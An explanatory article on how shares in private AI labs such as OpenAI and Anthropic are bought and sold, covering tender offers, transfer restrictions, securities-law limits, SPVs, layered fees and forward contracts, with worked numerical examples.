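# Secondary share sales, special purpose vehicles and transfer restrictions at private AI labs

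## How can anyone buy shares in an AI lab that is not on a stock exchange?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which make the AI models ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, were private companies for most of their history, so no stock exchange listed their shares. Employees still sold shares to investment funds, funds sold to other funds, and brokers and websites offered interests in the labs to people who had never dealt with the labs. The labs tried to keep a say in who bought, mostly through approval rules in their bylaws and share contracts. Whether these rules give a lab real control over who owns it, including foreign owners, depends first on what the buyer gets in each kind of deal and whose name the company records as the shareholder.

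### Which labs are still private

A private company is one that has not registered its shares with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, for sale to the public. It usually goes public through an initial public offering (IPO), in which it files a registration statement with its accounts and a list of risks, sells shares to the public and joins an exchange. Until then outsiders learn little, because most companies that sell shares privately file no annual or quarterly reports, according to the SEC's investor bulletin *Private Placements under Regulation D*. In *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, O'Brien (2026) noted in June that OpenAI, by then worth $852 billion, had not publicly disclosed how much money it was making. Anthropic's registration statement of October 2026 ran to 335 pages, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). Before that, much of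 its headline data had come out through leaked drafts and an investor day.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI is the only one of the three still private. It filed confidentially for an IPO in June and said that some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company", O'Brien reported. On 4 November its president, Greg Brockman, said that it expected to be ready for an offering in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). On 1 December, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) put the IPO in the first half of 2027 and noted that the company had earlier expected to list in 2026.

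Anthropic was private until 19 November 2026, when its shares began trading on the Nasdaq. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, had gone public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). xAI never listed under its own name. SpaceX already owned it before the offering, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), so investors who want a stake in xAI now buy SpaceX shares.

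### New shares, old shares and who has them

In a primary sale, a private company raises money by issuing new shares to investors. OpenAI was attempting one at the start of December 2026. EconoTimes reported that it wanted up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after cutting back a plan for $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more when investors showed less interest than it expected. In a secondary sale, a shareholder sells their shares to another investor, and the company receives no money.

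Suppose a lab has 900 shares outstanding. If it issues 100 new shares to a fund (a primary sale), the fund owns 10% of the lab and every earlier holder's percentage shrinks by a tenth. If a founder instead sells the fund 100 of her own shares (a secondary sale), the fund owns about 11%, her percentage falls, and nobody else's changes. The lab negotiates directly with the investor in a primary sale and can walk away, but in a secondary sale the founder picks the buyer and the lab has only the approval rights it wrote into its documents beforehand. Disputes over control are therefore mostly about secondary sales.

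Several kinds of holder have shares to sell:

- Founders receive theirs when the company starts.
- Employees receive stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, or stock units, which are promises of shares once the employee has served a set time or the company has reached some milestone. Someone with unexercised options does not own any stock yet.
- Venture funds, which invest other people's money in young companies, buy in primary sales. They usually get preferred stock, which comes with rights that the common stock of founders and employees lacks.
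- Strategic partners have a business interest in the lab beyond the return on their shares. Microsoft is one at OpenAI. At Anthropic, Allocations, a firm that sets up investment vehicles, singled out Amazon and Google as holders to look for in the company's filing. Google is also a large supplier: Parekh put Anthropic's spending commitments to Google Cloud at about $115 billion.

OpenAI has an unusual owner as well, since a nonprofit still formally controls the company.

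Holders are sometimes forced to sell. After the crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt, several investment firms set up investment vehicles to buy its Anthropic shares, The Information reported. Around the same time, the venture firm Thrive Capital led a purchase of existing OpenAI shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about a tenth of its value in June 2026. Both labs were private, so anyone who wanted to profit from a rise like that had to find a holder willing to sell.

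### Whose name the company writes down

Every corporation keeps a stock ledger, its official list of stockholders. The person or entity listed on it is the record holder. Delaware corporate law governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, and under that law the ledger determines who may vote at a stockholders' meeting. The beneficial owner is the person who ultimately receives the gains from the shares or controls them, whether or not that person is on the ledger.

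Suppose an engineer, Ana, holds 10,000 shares of a private lab and agrees to sell them for $100 each to Birch LLC, a company that ten investors set up for this purchase with $100,000 each. If the lab accepts the transfer, it replaces Ana's name on the ledger with Birch's, and Birch becomes the record holder. One of the ten investors is a company wholly owned by a man named Carl. If the shares rise to $150, Birch's holding gains $500,000, and Carl's share of that gain is $50,000 before fees. Carl is a beneficial owner of lab shares, though the lab may never have heard of him. He has no vote at the lab because Birch's manager casts it. The manager also counts as a beneficial owner because he or she controls the shares. This makes it hard to identify a single owner, since the gains and the votes can belong to different people.

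If the lab refuses the transfer, Ana stays on the ledger and has Birch's million dollars, while Birch has at best a claim against her. In May 2026, while it was still private, Anthropic threatened buyers with roughly this outcome, warning that it would not recognise unapproved transfers "on our books and records". Axios' *Anthropic raises alarm over secondary share sales* (2026) concluded that many people, and perhaps institutions, might think they had Anthropic shares when they did not.

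It is normal for investors to hold shares through an intermediary, and this is not by itself a sign that anyone is hiding. When an ordinary venture fund buys shares, the fund's name is on the company's ledger, but the money comes from its limited partners, typically pension funds, university endowments and wealthy families. The Information reported that Thrive added another intermediary in the OpenAI purchase, a vehicle of less than $10 million that gave its limited partners some extra exposure to the company.

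### Why the law limits who can buy and resell

Under US securities law, a company may not offer or sell securities unless it registers the offering with the SEC or qualifies for an exemption. Registration requires detailed disclosure, but private sales under an exemption can go ahead with very little. The law therefore mostly limits those sales to accredited investors, on the reasoning that they are, in the SEC bulletin's words, "able to fend for themselves or sustain the risk of loss". Under the most common exemption, Rule 506(b), a company may sell to any number of accredited investors and to at most 35 other people, who must understand finance well enough to judge the deal, and it may not advertise. Rule 506(c) permits advertising, but every buyer must be accredited and the company must take reasonable steps to verify that they are.

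An individual qualifies as an accredited investor with an income above $200,000 in each of the past two years ($300,000 with a spouse or partner) and the expectation of the same this year, or with a net worth above $1 million, excluding their main home. Certain licences for finance professionals also count. Many kinds of entity qualify with more than $5 million in assets, and an entity whose owners are all accredited qualifies at any size, as the SEC's *Accredited Investors* (2024) explains. That last test suits a vehicle like Birch. On 30 September 2026 the SEC (2026) asked for public comment on letting people qualify through an exam or through credentials such as an accountant's licence, but it has not adopted either idea. These tests concern money and financial knowledge, not citizenship, so accreditation does not screen for foreign ownership.

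The limits on resale follow from the same logic. If an accredited investor could buy privately on Monday and sell to the general public on Tuesday, companies could reach the public through middlemen and never register anything. So shares from a private sale are "restricted securities", and the holder needs an exemption of their own to resell them. Shares from employee stock plans fall under the same restriction, according to the SEC's *Rule 144* (2013), a guide to the exemption that holders most often use for selling to the public. The rule works mainly through a waiting period:

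- The holder must wait one year if the company files no periodic reports, and six months if it does.
- The clock starts when the holder has paid for the shares in full. For an employee with options it starts on the day of exercise, however long ago the company granted them.
- A buyer may add the time for which the previous owner held the shares, provided that the previous owner was not an affiliate, meaning an insider such as a director, an executive or a large shareholder in a position of control.
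- After a year, a holder who is not an affiliate can sell without meeting the rule's other conditions. Affiliates still face limits on how much they sell and how.

According to the guide, restricted shares almost always carry a legend, a printed notice that the holder may not freely resell them. Only the transfer agent, the firm that handles changes of ownership for the company, can remove the legend, and it will not do so without the company's consent. If the company and the holder disagree, the SEC does not intervene, and state law governs the dispute. The consent requirement matters more for control than the waiting period does, because the company can hold up a public sale even after the federal waiting period ends. This matters less at a private company, whose shares have no public market. Holders there sell privately under other exemptions, and the shares can remain restricted in the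 buyer's hands.

Federal law limits resale to protect buyers, and its main limit lapses with time. Companies write their own transfer restrictions, such as Anthropic's approval rules, for their own reasons, and these can last as long as the company stays private. A listing removes most of the obstacles for a new buyer. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for retail investors. Since 19 November, anyone with a brokerage account has been able to buy the stock without proving their income or net worth.

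### Six routes to a stake

While a lab is private, an outsider can get a stake, or something resembling one, in six ways. They run roughly from the closest to the stock ledger to the farthest from it:

1. In a tender offer, eligible holders may sell some of their shares at one price during a limited time, and the buyer goes onto the ledger.
2. In an approved private sale, a single holder finds a buyer, often through a broker, and the company agrees to record the transfer.
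3. A listed fund buys a stake in the lab and sells its own shares on an exchange, so that its investors own the fund and the fund owns the stake.
4. A special purpose vehicle (SPV), such as Birch, pools investors' money for a single investment, and only the vehicle can appear on the ledger.
5. Under a forward contract, a holder stays on the ledger and promises to deliver the shares, or their value, later, usually after a listing.
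6. A share-linked token is a blockchain token whose price or payout follows the company's shares, with or without any shares behind it.

The order is only rough because the routes can be combined. A listed fund can hold its stake through an SPV, and an SPV may own no shares at all, only a contract with someone who does. Axios called such contracts nearly impossible for companies to police. The authorised holder's name stays on the ledger, so a company can't detect the contract there. Each added layer also adds a party the buyer must rely on for payment.

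### Why it matters who owns a lab

A share in an AI lab gives its owner no right or access to the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with a copy and enough computers could use to run it. Ownership can matter for security in less direct ways. Shares can carry votes, though a small holder's votes have almost no effect: $10 million of OpenAI stock at the June 2026 valuation is about 0.001% of the company, and the nonprofit's control outranks the other holders in any case. A rival government could learn something about a lab's plans through information rights, such as regular financial reports or a seat in the boardroom, but large investors generally negotiate these with the company, and a buyer three layers away from the ledger has nobody to negotiate with. Investors can also influence management without votes. The SEC's definition of control covers the power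 to direct a company's policies "by contract, or otherwise", and a lab that needs an investor's next billion has a reason to listen to that investor. Secondary buyers have less of this leverage, since none of their money reaches the lab. Even a small, indirect stake can still make its owner richer. If that owner is a hostile state or someone acting for one, part of the lab's growth in value ends up funding an adversary, and the lab's ledger may show only the name of a vehicle like Birch.

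## How do employees and early investors sell with the company's approval?

Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have sold mostly through tender offers. By June 2026 OpenAI had completed at least eight company-run sales in five years, which paid its employees more than $9 billion. Holders at the two labs together had cashed out about $14 billion, according to estimates from The Information that Wilson relayed in *AI liquidity* (2026).

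The labs run these sales largely to keep their staff. Employees may owe tax on stock pay before they can sell the stock, and competitors offer large sums to those willing to leave. Meta was recruiting researchers with nine-figure pay packages when OpenAI arranged its 2025 sale (Ghaffary, *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX*, 2025).

### A tender offer, step by step

In a tender offer, the company's board first decides how much stock can be sold and waives the company's transfer restrictions for that sale, including any right of first refusal (a right to buy the shares on the terms an outsider has offered). Management then chooses the buyers and agrees a price with them, often the price of the latest funding round. In late 2024, for example, OpenAI arranged for the Japanese investment group SoftBank to buy up to $1.6 billion of stock at $210 a share. That price matched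 the $157 billion valuation from OpenAI's October funding round, according to *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees* (Goldman, 2024).

Next the company decides who may sell and how much. OpenAI opened the SoftBank sale to the roughly 400 current and former employees who had received their stock units more than two years earlier. Each could sell up to $10 million of vested (fully earned) stock, or about 47,600 shares.

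The company sends these holders the terms, and they choose whether to sell and how many shares to offer. The SEC's Rule 14e-1, which also covers private companies, normally requires the offer to stay open for at least 20 business days, and for at least 10 business days after any change in the price. In the SoftBank sale, holders had until 24 December to decide.

At the deadline the company adds up the offers. If holders have offered no more than the buyers agreed to take, everyone sells all the shares they offered. If they have offered more, the company cuts each person's offer by the same percentage. For example, if the buyers will take $6 billion of stock and holders offer $8 billion, each person sells 75% of what they offered, so an employee who offered 4,000 shares sells 3,000.

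A private company doesn't have to cut every seller back by the same proportion. The federal rules that require equal proportions, and an offer open to every holder of the same class of stock, apply to companies that have registered their shares with the SEC. OpenAI puts current employees first. If current employees had offered $5 billion of the $8 billion in shares, they would sell all of it, leaving $1 billion of demand for the $3 billion that former employees had offered. A former employee who offered 4,000 shares would sell about 1,333.

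Next, at settlement, the buyers pay, the company withholds any tax the sellers owe, and it updates the stock ledger by reducing the sellers' holdings and entering the buyers as record holders. Because the company arranged the sale, a tender buyer doesn't run Birch's risk of a refused transfer.

### The dispute over former OpenAI employees

This freedom to favour some sellers caused a dispute at OpenAI in 2024. The company had held three tender rounds by then, the first in 2021, and former employees were typically allowed to sell months after current ones, according to Newsio's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control* (2024), a repost of CNBC's reporting. In at least two rounds, former employees could sell only up to $2 million each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. OpenAI also excluded former employees who had joined competitors.

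Some former employees worried about losing their stake altogether. OpenAI's documents allowed it to redeem a holder's interest for cash at "fair market value", at any time and in its "sole and absolute discretion". OpenAI also controlled access to the tenders, which gave it considerable power over former employees. There was no public market and no IPO in sight, so those who fell out with the company had nowhere else to sell.

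OpenAI backed down in June 2024. It told holders that current and former staff would have the same sales limit, that people at competitors could take part, and that it would not enforce the forced redemption clause, according to Newsio's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024). The only preference it kept was to give current staff priority when a tender is oversubscribed.

That preference could still matter a lot. In the SoftBank sale six months later, the eligible stock was worth $2 billion and SoftBank had agreed to buy at most $1.6 billion. If everyone had sold as much as the rules allowed, former employees would have absorbed the whole $400 million shortfall. OpenAI guaranteed that each of them could sell $2 million, which had previously been their maximum. The change did help people at competitors. Goldman noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who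 had left OpenAI to found Anthropic, seemed to meet the criteria for selling any OpenAI stock they still held.

### The main sales of 2025 and 2026

In the best-documented sale, in October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock at a $500 billion valuation. OpenAI declined to comment, but Bloomberg, CNBC and Reuters each reported those figures, citing people familiar with the deal; the Reuters account appears in RTÉ's *OpenAI hits $500 billion valuation after share sale*. The buyers included Thrive Capital, SoftBank, the investment firm Dragoneer, the fund manager T. Rowe Price and MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed investment company. Together they bought about 1.3% of OpenAI. The $500 billion valuation is the price they paid per share multiplied by the total number of shares.

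Employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, about 64% of the $10.3 billion OpenAI had authorised, and a person briefed on internal discussions said the company took their selling less than the limit as a vote of confidence, according to Newsio's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (2025). That interpretation suits OpenAI, but the sale slightly exceeded the roughly $6 billion planned in August, which Clark reported in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (2025).

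The cap per person also held sales down. OpenAI had raised it from $10 million to $30 million at the investors' request, and about 75 of the more than 600 sellers reached it, according to Wall Street Journal figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*. Those 75 sold about $2.25 billion, a third of the total, and some might well have sold more without the cap. The rest sold around $8 million each on average. For comparison, Wilson cited data from Carta, which makes software for keeping share records, showing that staff at private companies sold about $1.7 billion of stock in all of 2025, though that figure can't include OpenAI.

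Anthropic's first employee share sale came later and was smaller. The company bought the shares itself in May 2025, and The Information expected the total to be several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In the second sale, in early 2026, outside investors were to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of stock, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Opens $5–6Bn Employee Share Sale at $350Bn Valuation*.

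The second sale probably fell short of its planned size. By rough estimates, holders at both labs had cashed out $14 billion by June, and OpenAI's employees accounted for more than $9 billion of that, which leaves less than $5 billion for everything Anthropic's holders sold. Keeping their shares would have been sensible, because investors were offering much higher prices by mid-April. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026) reports offers to put money into Anthropic at a valuation of about $800 billion or more, which is more than double the tender's valuation.

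In OpenAI's next big sale, in August 2026, the company itself bought about $7 billion of stock from employees at an $852 billion valuation, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*. A buyback like this adds no new shareholders, and everyone who keeps their shares ends up owning a slightly larger percentage of the company. But the company has to find the cash. At a lab that spends more than it earns, that cash ultimately comes from selling new shares to investors the lab chooses.

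| Sale | Amount | Valuation | Buyer | Who could sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Several hundred million dollars (expected) | $61.5 billion | Anthropic | Current and former staff with two years' service; up to 20% of their shares and $2 million each |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $500 billion | Thrive, SoftBank, Dragoneer, MGX, T. Rowe Price and others | Current and former staff who had held shares for two years; up to $30 million each |
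| Anthropic, early 2026 | $5–6 billion (planned) | $350 billion | Outside investors | Current and former staff with one year's service |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About $7 billion | $852 billion | OpenAI | Current and former staff |

Some of these valuations include the money from the latest funding round and some don't, which makes them look further apart than they are. Wilson gave $58 billion for Anthropic's first sale, for instance, and said OpenAI was planning its 2026 tender at $730 billion "before new money". If a company with 730 shares worth $1 billion each sells 122 new shares at the same price, its valuation rises from $730 billion (pre-money) to $852 billion (post-money), but its share price doesn't change. OpenAI raised $122 billion in its March 2026 round, so the $730 billion and $852 billion figures for its tender describe the same share price.

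The distinction also matters for working out what a seller gave up. Anthropic's share price in its May round was about 2.4 times the price in the tender, ignoring any shares it issued in between for other purposes. This figure compares the $380 billion valuation after February's $30 billion round with the $900 billion valuation before May's $65 billion round. Comparing the tender's $350 billion valuation with the $965 billion valuation after the May round gives 2.8 times, which is too high because it includes money that investors paid in. An employee who sold $1 million of stock in the tender gave up shares that were worth about $2.4 million by the end of May.

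### Selling to a buyer of one's own

A holder who doesn't want to wait for a tender, or who wants to sell more than the cap allows, can look for their own buyer through a broker or an online marketplace. Suppose Ana, the engineer with 10,000 shares, uses a broker, who finds Birch. Ana and Birch sign an agreement at $100 a share that takes effect only if the lab approves. Ana then sends the lab a notice with the buyer's name, the number of shares and the price. The lab, and often its large investors, have a fixed period, commonly around 30 days, to decide whether to buy the shares themselves at $100. If they pass and the lab consents, Birch pays, the broker takes its commission, and the lab records Birch in the ledger.

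These sales take the lab far more work than a tender, relative to the money involved. It has to vet a new buyer for every $1 million sale, and it gains nothing from adding a shareholder it doesn't know. A lab that runs regular tenders can refuse all such requests. Anthropic seems to have done so. While Anthropic was still private, the share marketplace Forge Global told potential investors that the company did not allow direct share transfers or fund investments.

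RealClearMarkets' *With Anthropic, Do Investors Own What They Think They Own?*, an opinion piece from May 2026, argued that Anthropic held back employee sales because they could lower the price of its next funding round. Employee sales could plausibly have that effect, because an investor who can buy from employees has less need to buy from the company. But the piece offers no evidence that this was Anthropic's motive, and the company had been resisting offers from investors a month earlier, which makes it less likely that it feared weak demand. Anthropic may equally well have wanted to choose its own shareholders.

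### A venture firm sells to itself

A venture fund must usually sell its holdings and return the money to its limited partners after about ten years, but a company like OpenAI can stay private for longer. One solution is a continuation fund, which the venture firm sets up with money from new investors to buy chosen holdings from the old fund. The old fund's limited partners can take cash or move their stake into the new fund, and the firm continues to manage the shares.

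*Lightspeed is selling its OpenAI stake* (Dina, 2026) reports that the venture firm Lightspeed was seeking about $600 million for a fund of this kind in August 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic were both private. The main asset was an OpenAI stake, and the lead buyer was Coller Capital, a firm that buys into private funds. The new fund was also to invest in Anthropic. Bloomberg described this as a new commitment, so a limited partner who stayed in would keep the old holdings and also take on a new investment in Anthropic at or near its peak price.

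Lightspeed has a conflict of interest because it sells on behalf of the old fund's investors and also manages the fund that buys. Suppose the OpenAI stake is worth $300 million at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March round. At the $908 billion that secondary marketplaces were quoting in July, the same stake is worth about $320 million. The choice between these prices shifts about $20 million from one group of Lightspeed's clients to the other. It also affects Lightspeed's own income, since managers typically take a share of each fund's profits. Coller provides some protection against too high a price because it answers to its own investors. It has no reason to object to too low a price, so the old fund's limited partners have to watch for that themselves.

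A lab's control over a transfer between two funds with the same manager depends on its contracts. Investor agreements often allow these transfers without the approval that a sale to an outsider would need. The lab's shareholder ledger then lists a new fund under the same manager, although most of the fund's money may come from new investors.

### What a price means when hardly anyone sells

Secondary marketplaces and brokers quote prices for private shares, and the press turns these into valuations. Prices in July 2026 implied that Anthropic was worth $1.2 trillion and OpenAI $908 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI*). These valuations were 24% higher than in Anthropic's May funding round and 7% higher than in OpenAI's March round. Brokers also reported that almost nobody was willing to sell Anthropic shares.

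Suppose a company has 10 billion shares and one holder sells 1,000 of them for $120 each. Multiplying $120 by 10 billion gives an implied valuation of $1.2 trillion, based on a $120,000 trade. The trade shows that one eager buyer would pay $120 for a small number of shares. It is poor evidence of what the price would be if holders of 5% of the company, $60 billion of stock at that price, all tried to sell in the same month. A quote can be even weaker evidence, because it may be only an asking price that no buyer has accepted.

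The $1.2 trillion figure for Anthropic may also reflect more than the value of its shares. If the company was refusing direct transfers, as Forge Global said, then much of what changed hands at that valuation was probably something other than shares on Anthropic's ledger, such as interests in a vehicle that held some. The price of such an interest also reflects the vehicle's fees and the chance that the buyer never receives any shares.

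Tender prices are better evidence than the quotes because billions of dollars of shares are sold at them, but they aren't market prices either, because the company negotiates them with buyers it has picked and limits how much each person can sell. The quotes still provide some evidence. In April the secondary market valued Anthropic at about $1 trillion, while investors were offering to put money into the company at a valuation of $800 billion or more. The May round valued it at $965 billion, much closer to the secondary figure.

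### What the company learns about the buyers

In a tender, the company knows who every buyer is before any shares change hands. It can ask where a buyer's money comes from and drop the buyer if it dislikes the answers. OpenAI arranged its October 2025 sale, so it knew that a Japanese group and MGX, a state-backed company from Abu Dhabi, were becoming shareholders or adding to their stakes. MGX called itself "a core partner to OpenAI" that had invested across several funding rounds. In an approved private sale, the company can ask the same questions, one buyer at a time.

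A lab usually knows only the name of the shareholder on its ledger. Suppose a foreign state's investment arm supplies a tenth of the money in a venture fund, and the fund buys $1 billion of a lab's shares in a tender. The state then has a $100 million interest in the lab, before fees, but the ledger shows only the fund. The lab could require the fund to disclose its investors as a condition of the sale, but funds commonly promise their investors confidentiality, and a lab that wants a well-known buyer at a good price may not insist.

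Even a full list would go out of date, because a limited partner can sell its interest in the fund, normally with the fund manager's consent. The lab is not a party to that sale, and its ledger does not change.

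## What does a buyer own through an SPV or a forward contract?

Someone who invests in a lab through a special purpose vehicle (SPV) owns an interest in the vehicle. The lab owes that person nothing, and the vehicle owes them only what its documents promise. Someone who buys a forward contract has a shareholder's promise to deliver shares later. Brokers sell both as "exposure" to OpenAI or Anthropic, so a buyer first has to find out what they are getting. The vehicle may hold shares on the lab's ledger, shares the lab refuses to record, an interest in another vehicle, a contract, or nothing.

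### How a sponsor sets up a vehicle

The sponsor is the person or firm that finds the shares, raises the money and registers a new entity. This entity is almost always a Delaware limited liability company (LLC) or limited partnership, according to Free Writings' *Understanding the Structure of a Single-Investment SPV*, a guide on a law-firm blog. A sponsor who does many deals may use a series LLC, a single company divided into compartments, each meant to have its own assets and investors. For cross-border deals, sponsors also register entities in places such as the Cayman Islands. Acquire.Fi's *What is an SPV (Special Purpose Vehicle)* attributes this to clear law and tax neutrality.

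Each investor then signs a subscription agreement, in which they state how much they are investing, confirm that they are accredited, and agree to be bound by the vehicle's operating agreement, which sets the fees and the sponsor's powers. Many sponsors hire an administrator to check identities, handle the money, keep the list of members and send out tax forms. Each of the ten investors in Birch, the vehicle from the earlier example, gets a 10% interest in it for $100,000 and signs nothing with the lab.

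A company that only holds securities must normally register with the SEC as an investment company, as mutual funds do. SPVs avoid this through one of two exemptions in the Investment Company Act of 1940. Section 3(c)(1) covers vehicles with no more than 100 beneficial owners. Section 3(c)(7) has no cap, but every investor must be a "qualified purchaser", which requires at least $5 million in investments for an individual and $25 million for an institution. A doctor who earns $300,000 a year is accredited and can join a 3(c)(1) vehicle, but probably can't join a 3(c)(7) one.

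With a cap of 100 investors, a vehicle that sells $10,000 stakes can raise only $1 million, which may be one reason sellers of small stakes run so many vehicles. Putting one vehicle inside another doesn't automatically avoid the cap, because the law sometimes counts each of the investing vehicle's own investors toward it.

The lab deals with a single stockholder, which helps it stay private. A company must start filing public reports once a class of its shares has 2,000 record holders, or 500 who are not accredited, according to *When Access to VC Becomes a Liability* (Stanford, Zheng and Wilkins, 2026), written for the data firm PitchBook.

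The sponsor typically makes all the vehicle's decisions, including how to vote, whether to sell in a tender offer and when to sell after a listing. It also reports what the stake is worth, which can affect its own fees. Delaware law lets the operating agreement reduce or remove the sponsor's fiduciary duties to act in the investors' interest, and Free Writings notes that many agreements do so. Investors can then sue only over conduct such as bad faith, gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A Birch investor who merely thinks the sponsor sold too early would probably have no case. Investors also usually need the sponsor's consent to sell their interests.

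### When the lab has approved the vehicle

The venture firm Menlo invested in Anthropic through an SPV around the start of 2024. Semafor's *Why hot AI startup Anthropic wanted a lower valuation* reports that some of the money came from Menlo's limited partners, who wanted to back Anthropic directly. Anthropic was raising the money itself, so it knew about the vehicle and had agreed to it. A vehicle like this has a stockholder's rights against the lab, plus any extra rights the sponsor negotiated. Its investors have a claim on the vehicle for their share of the proceeds after fees. They can lose money if the lab or the sponsor does badly, but they don't have to worry about whether the shares exist.

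SPVs have also bought existing shares openly. Two small venture firms, Soul Ventures and SparkLabs Global Ventures, used SPVs in the sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The Information reported that Soul did so partly to make it easier to buy more OpenAI shares later.

Buyers care whether an SPV is on the company's cap table, the record of who owns what. In March 2026, while Anthropic was private, a buyer in the broker Gracia Group's listing *Anthropic* sought up to $2.5 million of stock through an "SPV on cap table". The buyer offered a gross price of $313 a share, 21% above the price in Anthropic's latest funding round. Another Gracia Group listing specified a two-layer SPV. Anthropic stated in a public notice at the time that it did not allow SPVs, but Garfinkle (2026) reports in *Inside the fraud-ripe feeding frenzy to snag Anthropic shares* that it was common knowledge that some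 were on its cap table.

Even a vehicle listed on the company's share ledger may get fewer rights than the seller had with the same shares. If it buys preferred stock from a venture fund, the fund's rights to financial reports, its protection against dilution and its board observer seat may all end with the transfer, according to Free Writings' *Gaining Exposure Through Single-Investment SPVs*.

### When nobody asked the lab

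If Ana and Birch never ask the lab for approval, Birch has only a claim against Ana, just as if the lab had refused. Birch's ten investors have a claim only against Birch, whose sole asset is a possible lawsuit against Ana. According to Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Warns Against Investing in Its Stock*, OpenAI told buyers in 2025 that it would not recognise such a sale and that the sale would "carry no economic value to you".

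Whatever its position toward OpenAI, Birch might still recover something from Ana, but that may be little consolation. If a court unwinds the sale, Ana keeps the shares and Birch gets its $1 million back, provided she hasn't spent it. If the shares have risen from $100 to $300 in the meantime, she also keeps the $2 million gain, and Birch's investors have in effect lent her $1 million.

The investors can't easily sue Ana themselves, because her contract is with Birch. They may have a better claim against the sponsor if it told them that the lab had approved the purchase or that approval wasn't necessary. They would have to show that the statement was false and that they relied on it. A sponsor that disclosed the risk, even on page 40 of the offering document, is in a much stronger position.

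### Vehicles inside vehicles

A second vehicle, Cedar LLC, could collect $500,000 from its own investors and buy half the interests in Birch. The lab's ledger wouldn't change, which is part of the appeal, because a company can block a transfer of its shares more easily than a sale of interests in a vehicle that holds them.

A Cedar investor has a claim on Cedar, Cedar has a claim on Birch, and Birch has whatever it got from Ana. Only Cedar has a right to ask Birch for proof that Birch is on the ledger. Cedar's sponsor, which has already collected its fee, decides whether to ask for that proof and whether to sue if Birch can't provide it.

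A market insider told Garfinkle of several Anthropic SPVs with more than four layers. Different brokers repeatedly offered the same blocks of shares, and even with two layers, a buyer often couldn't tell who held the actual shares.

### What the layers cost

Each sponsor usually charges an upfront fee and carry, which is a share of the profit. Suppose an investor puts $100,000 into an outer vehicle with a 10% fee and 20% carry. The outer vehicle invests in an inner vehicle with a 5% fee and 10% carry, which buys shares that double in price. Each vehicle's carry applies to its gain over the amount it invested.

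| Step | Through two vehicles | Direct holder |
|---|---|---|
| Investor pays | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Left after the outer vehicle's 10% fee | $90,000 | – |
| Left after the inner vehicle's 5% fee, to buy shares | $85,500 | $100,000 |
| Value once the shares have doubled | $171,000 | $200,000 |
| After 10% carry on the inner vehicle's gain of $85,500 | $162,450 | – |
| After 20% carry on the outer vehicle's gain of $72,450 | $147,960 | $200,000 |

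The investor gained 48% on shares that gained 100%. The shares would have had to rise about 22% for the investor to break even. The outer sponsor calculates its carry on gains above the $90,000 it invested, so it takes carry on $10,000 that only makes up for its own fee. If carry applied only to gains above the investor's original $100,000, the investor would end up with $149,960.

These terms are moderate for the Anthropic market in May 2026. Garfinkle's insider described a chain with a one-time fee of 20%, another 2% a year, and more than 30% in carry. Over five years the fees come to 30%. If the vehicles took all of that in advance, $70,000 of the investor's $100,000 would buy shares. If the shares then doubled to $140,000, 30% carry on the $70,000 gain would leave the investor with $119,000. The shares would have to rise by about 61% before the investor made a profit.

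A sponsor can also make money without charging a visible fee by buying the shares itself and selling them to its own vehicle at a higher price. Under US law, a sponsor acting as an investment adviser may do this only if it discloses each sale in writing and gets the client's consent beforehand. *SEC Focuses on Pre-IPO Secondaries Market with Two Back-to-Back Actions*, by Shulga, Bobrow and Wilson, describes two cases the SEC brought over such sales in August 2026. In one, companies affiliated with the New York firm Adit Ventures allegedly bought an interest equal to about 13,100 SpaceX shares at $420 each and sold it to a client fund weeks later at $498, for a profit of about $1 million. Adit and its chief executive accepted court orders without admitting or denying the allegations.

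The other case concerns Andrew Spaventa, whose sales agents sold retirees interests in companies including Anthropic, according to Gerut's *Boiler room raised $74 million selling retirees SpaceX, Anduril, Anthropic, and Perplexity* (2026). The SEC alleges that the agents promised upfront fees of at most 12.5%, and often none, while investors paid on average 46% more than Spaventa had paid. At that markup, $100,000 buys shares that cost Spaventa about $68,500. The markups ranged from 27% to 91%, and the offering documents said only that the sellers "may" earn income on such sales, according to Cooley's *SEC eyes pre-IPO share sales as private market retail access expands* (2026). Spaventa denies the allegations.

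### Forward contracts

The buyer of a forward contract pays at the start but receives the shares only once the company's transfer restrictions no longer prevent the transfer. Until then, the seller remains the registered shareholder. Silver and Brannan (2022), in *SEC Releases Guidance Jeopardizing the Viability of Certain Pre-IPO Liquidity Products*, noted that buyers and sellers often make these contracts without involving the company.

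If Ana signs a forward contract to sell Birch her shares at $100 each, the lab still treats Ana as the shareholder, sends her any notices, and counts her votes. Any dividends also go to her, and Birch gets them only if the contract requires her to pass them on. If the lab exercises a right to repurchase her shares, she has none left to deliver to Birch.

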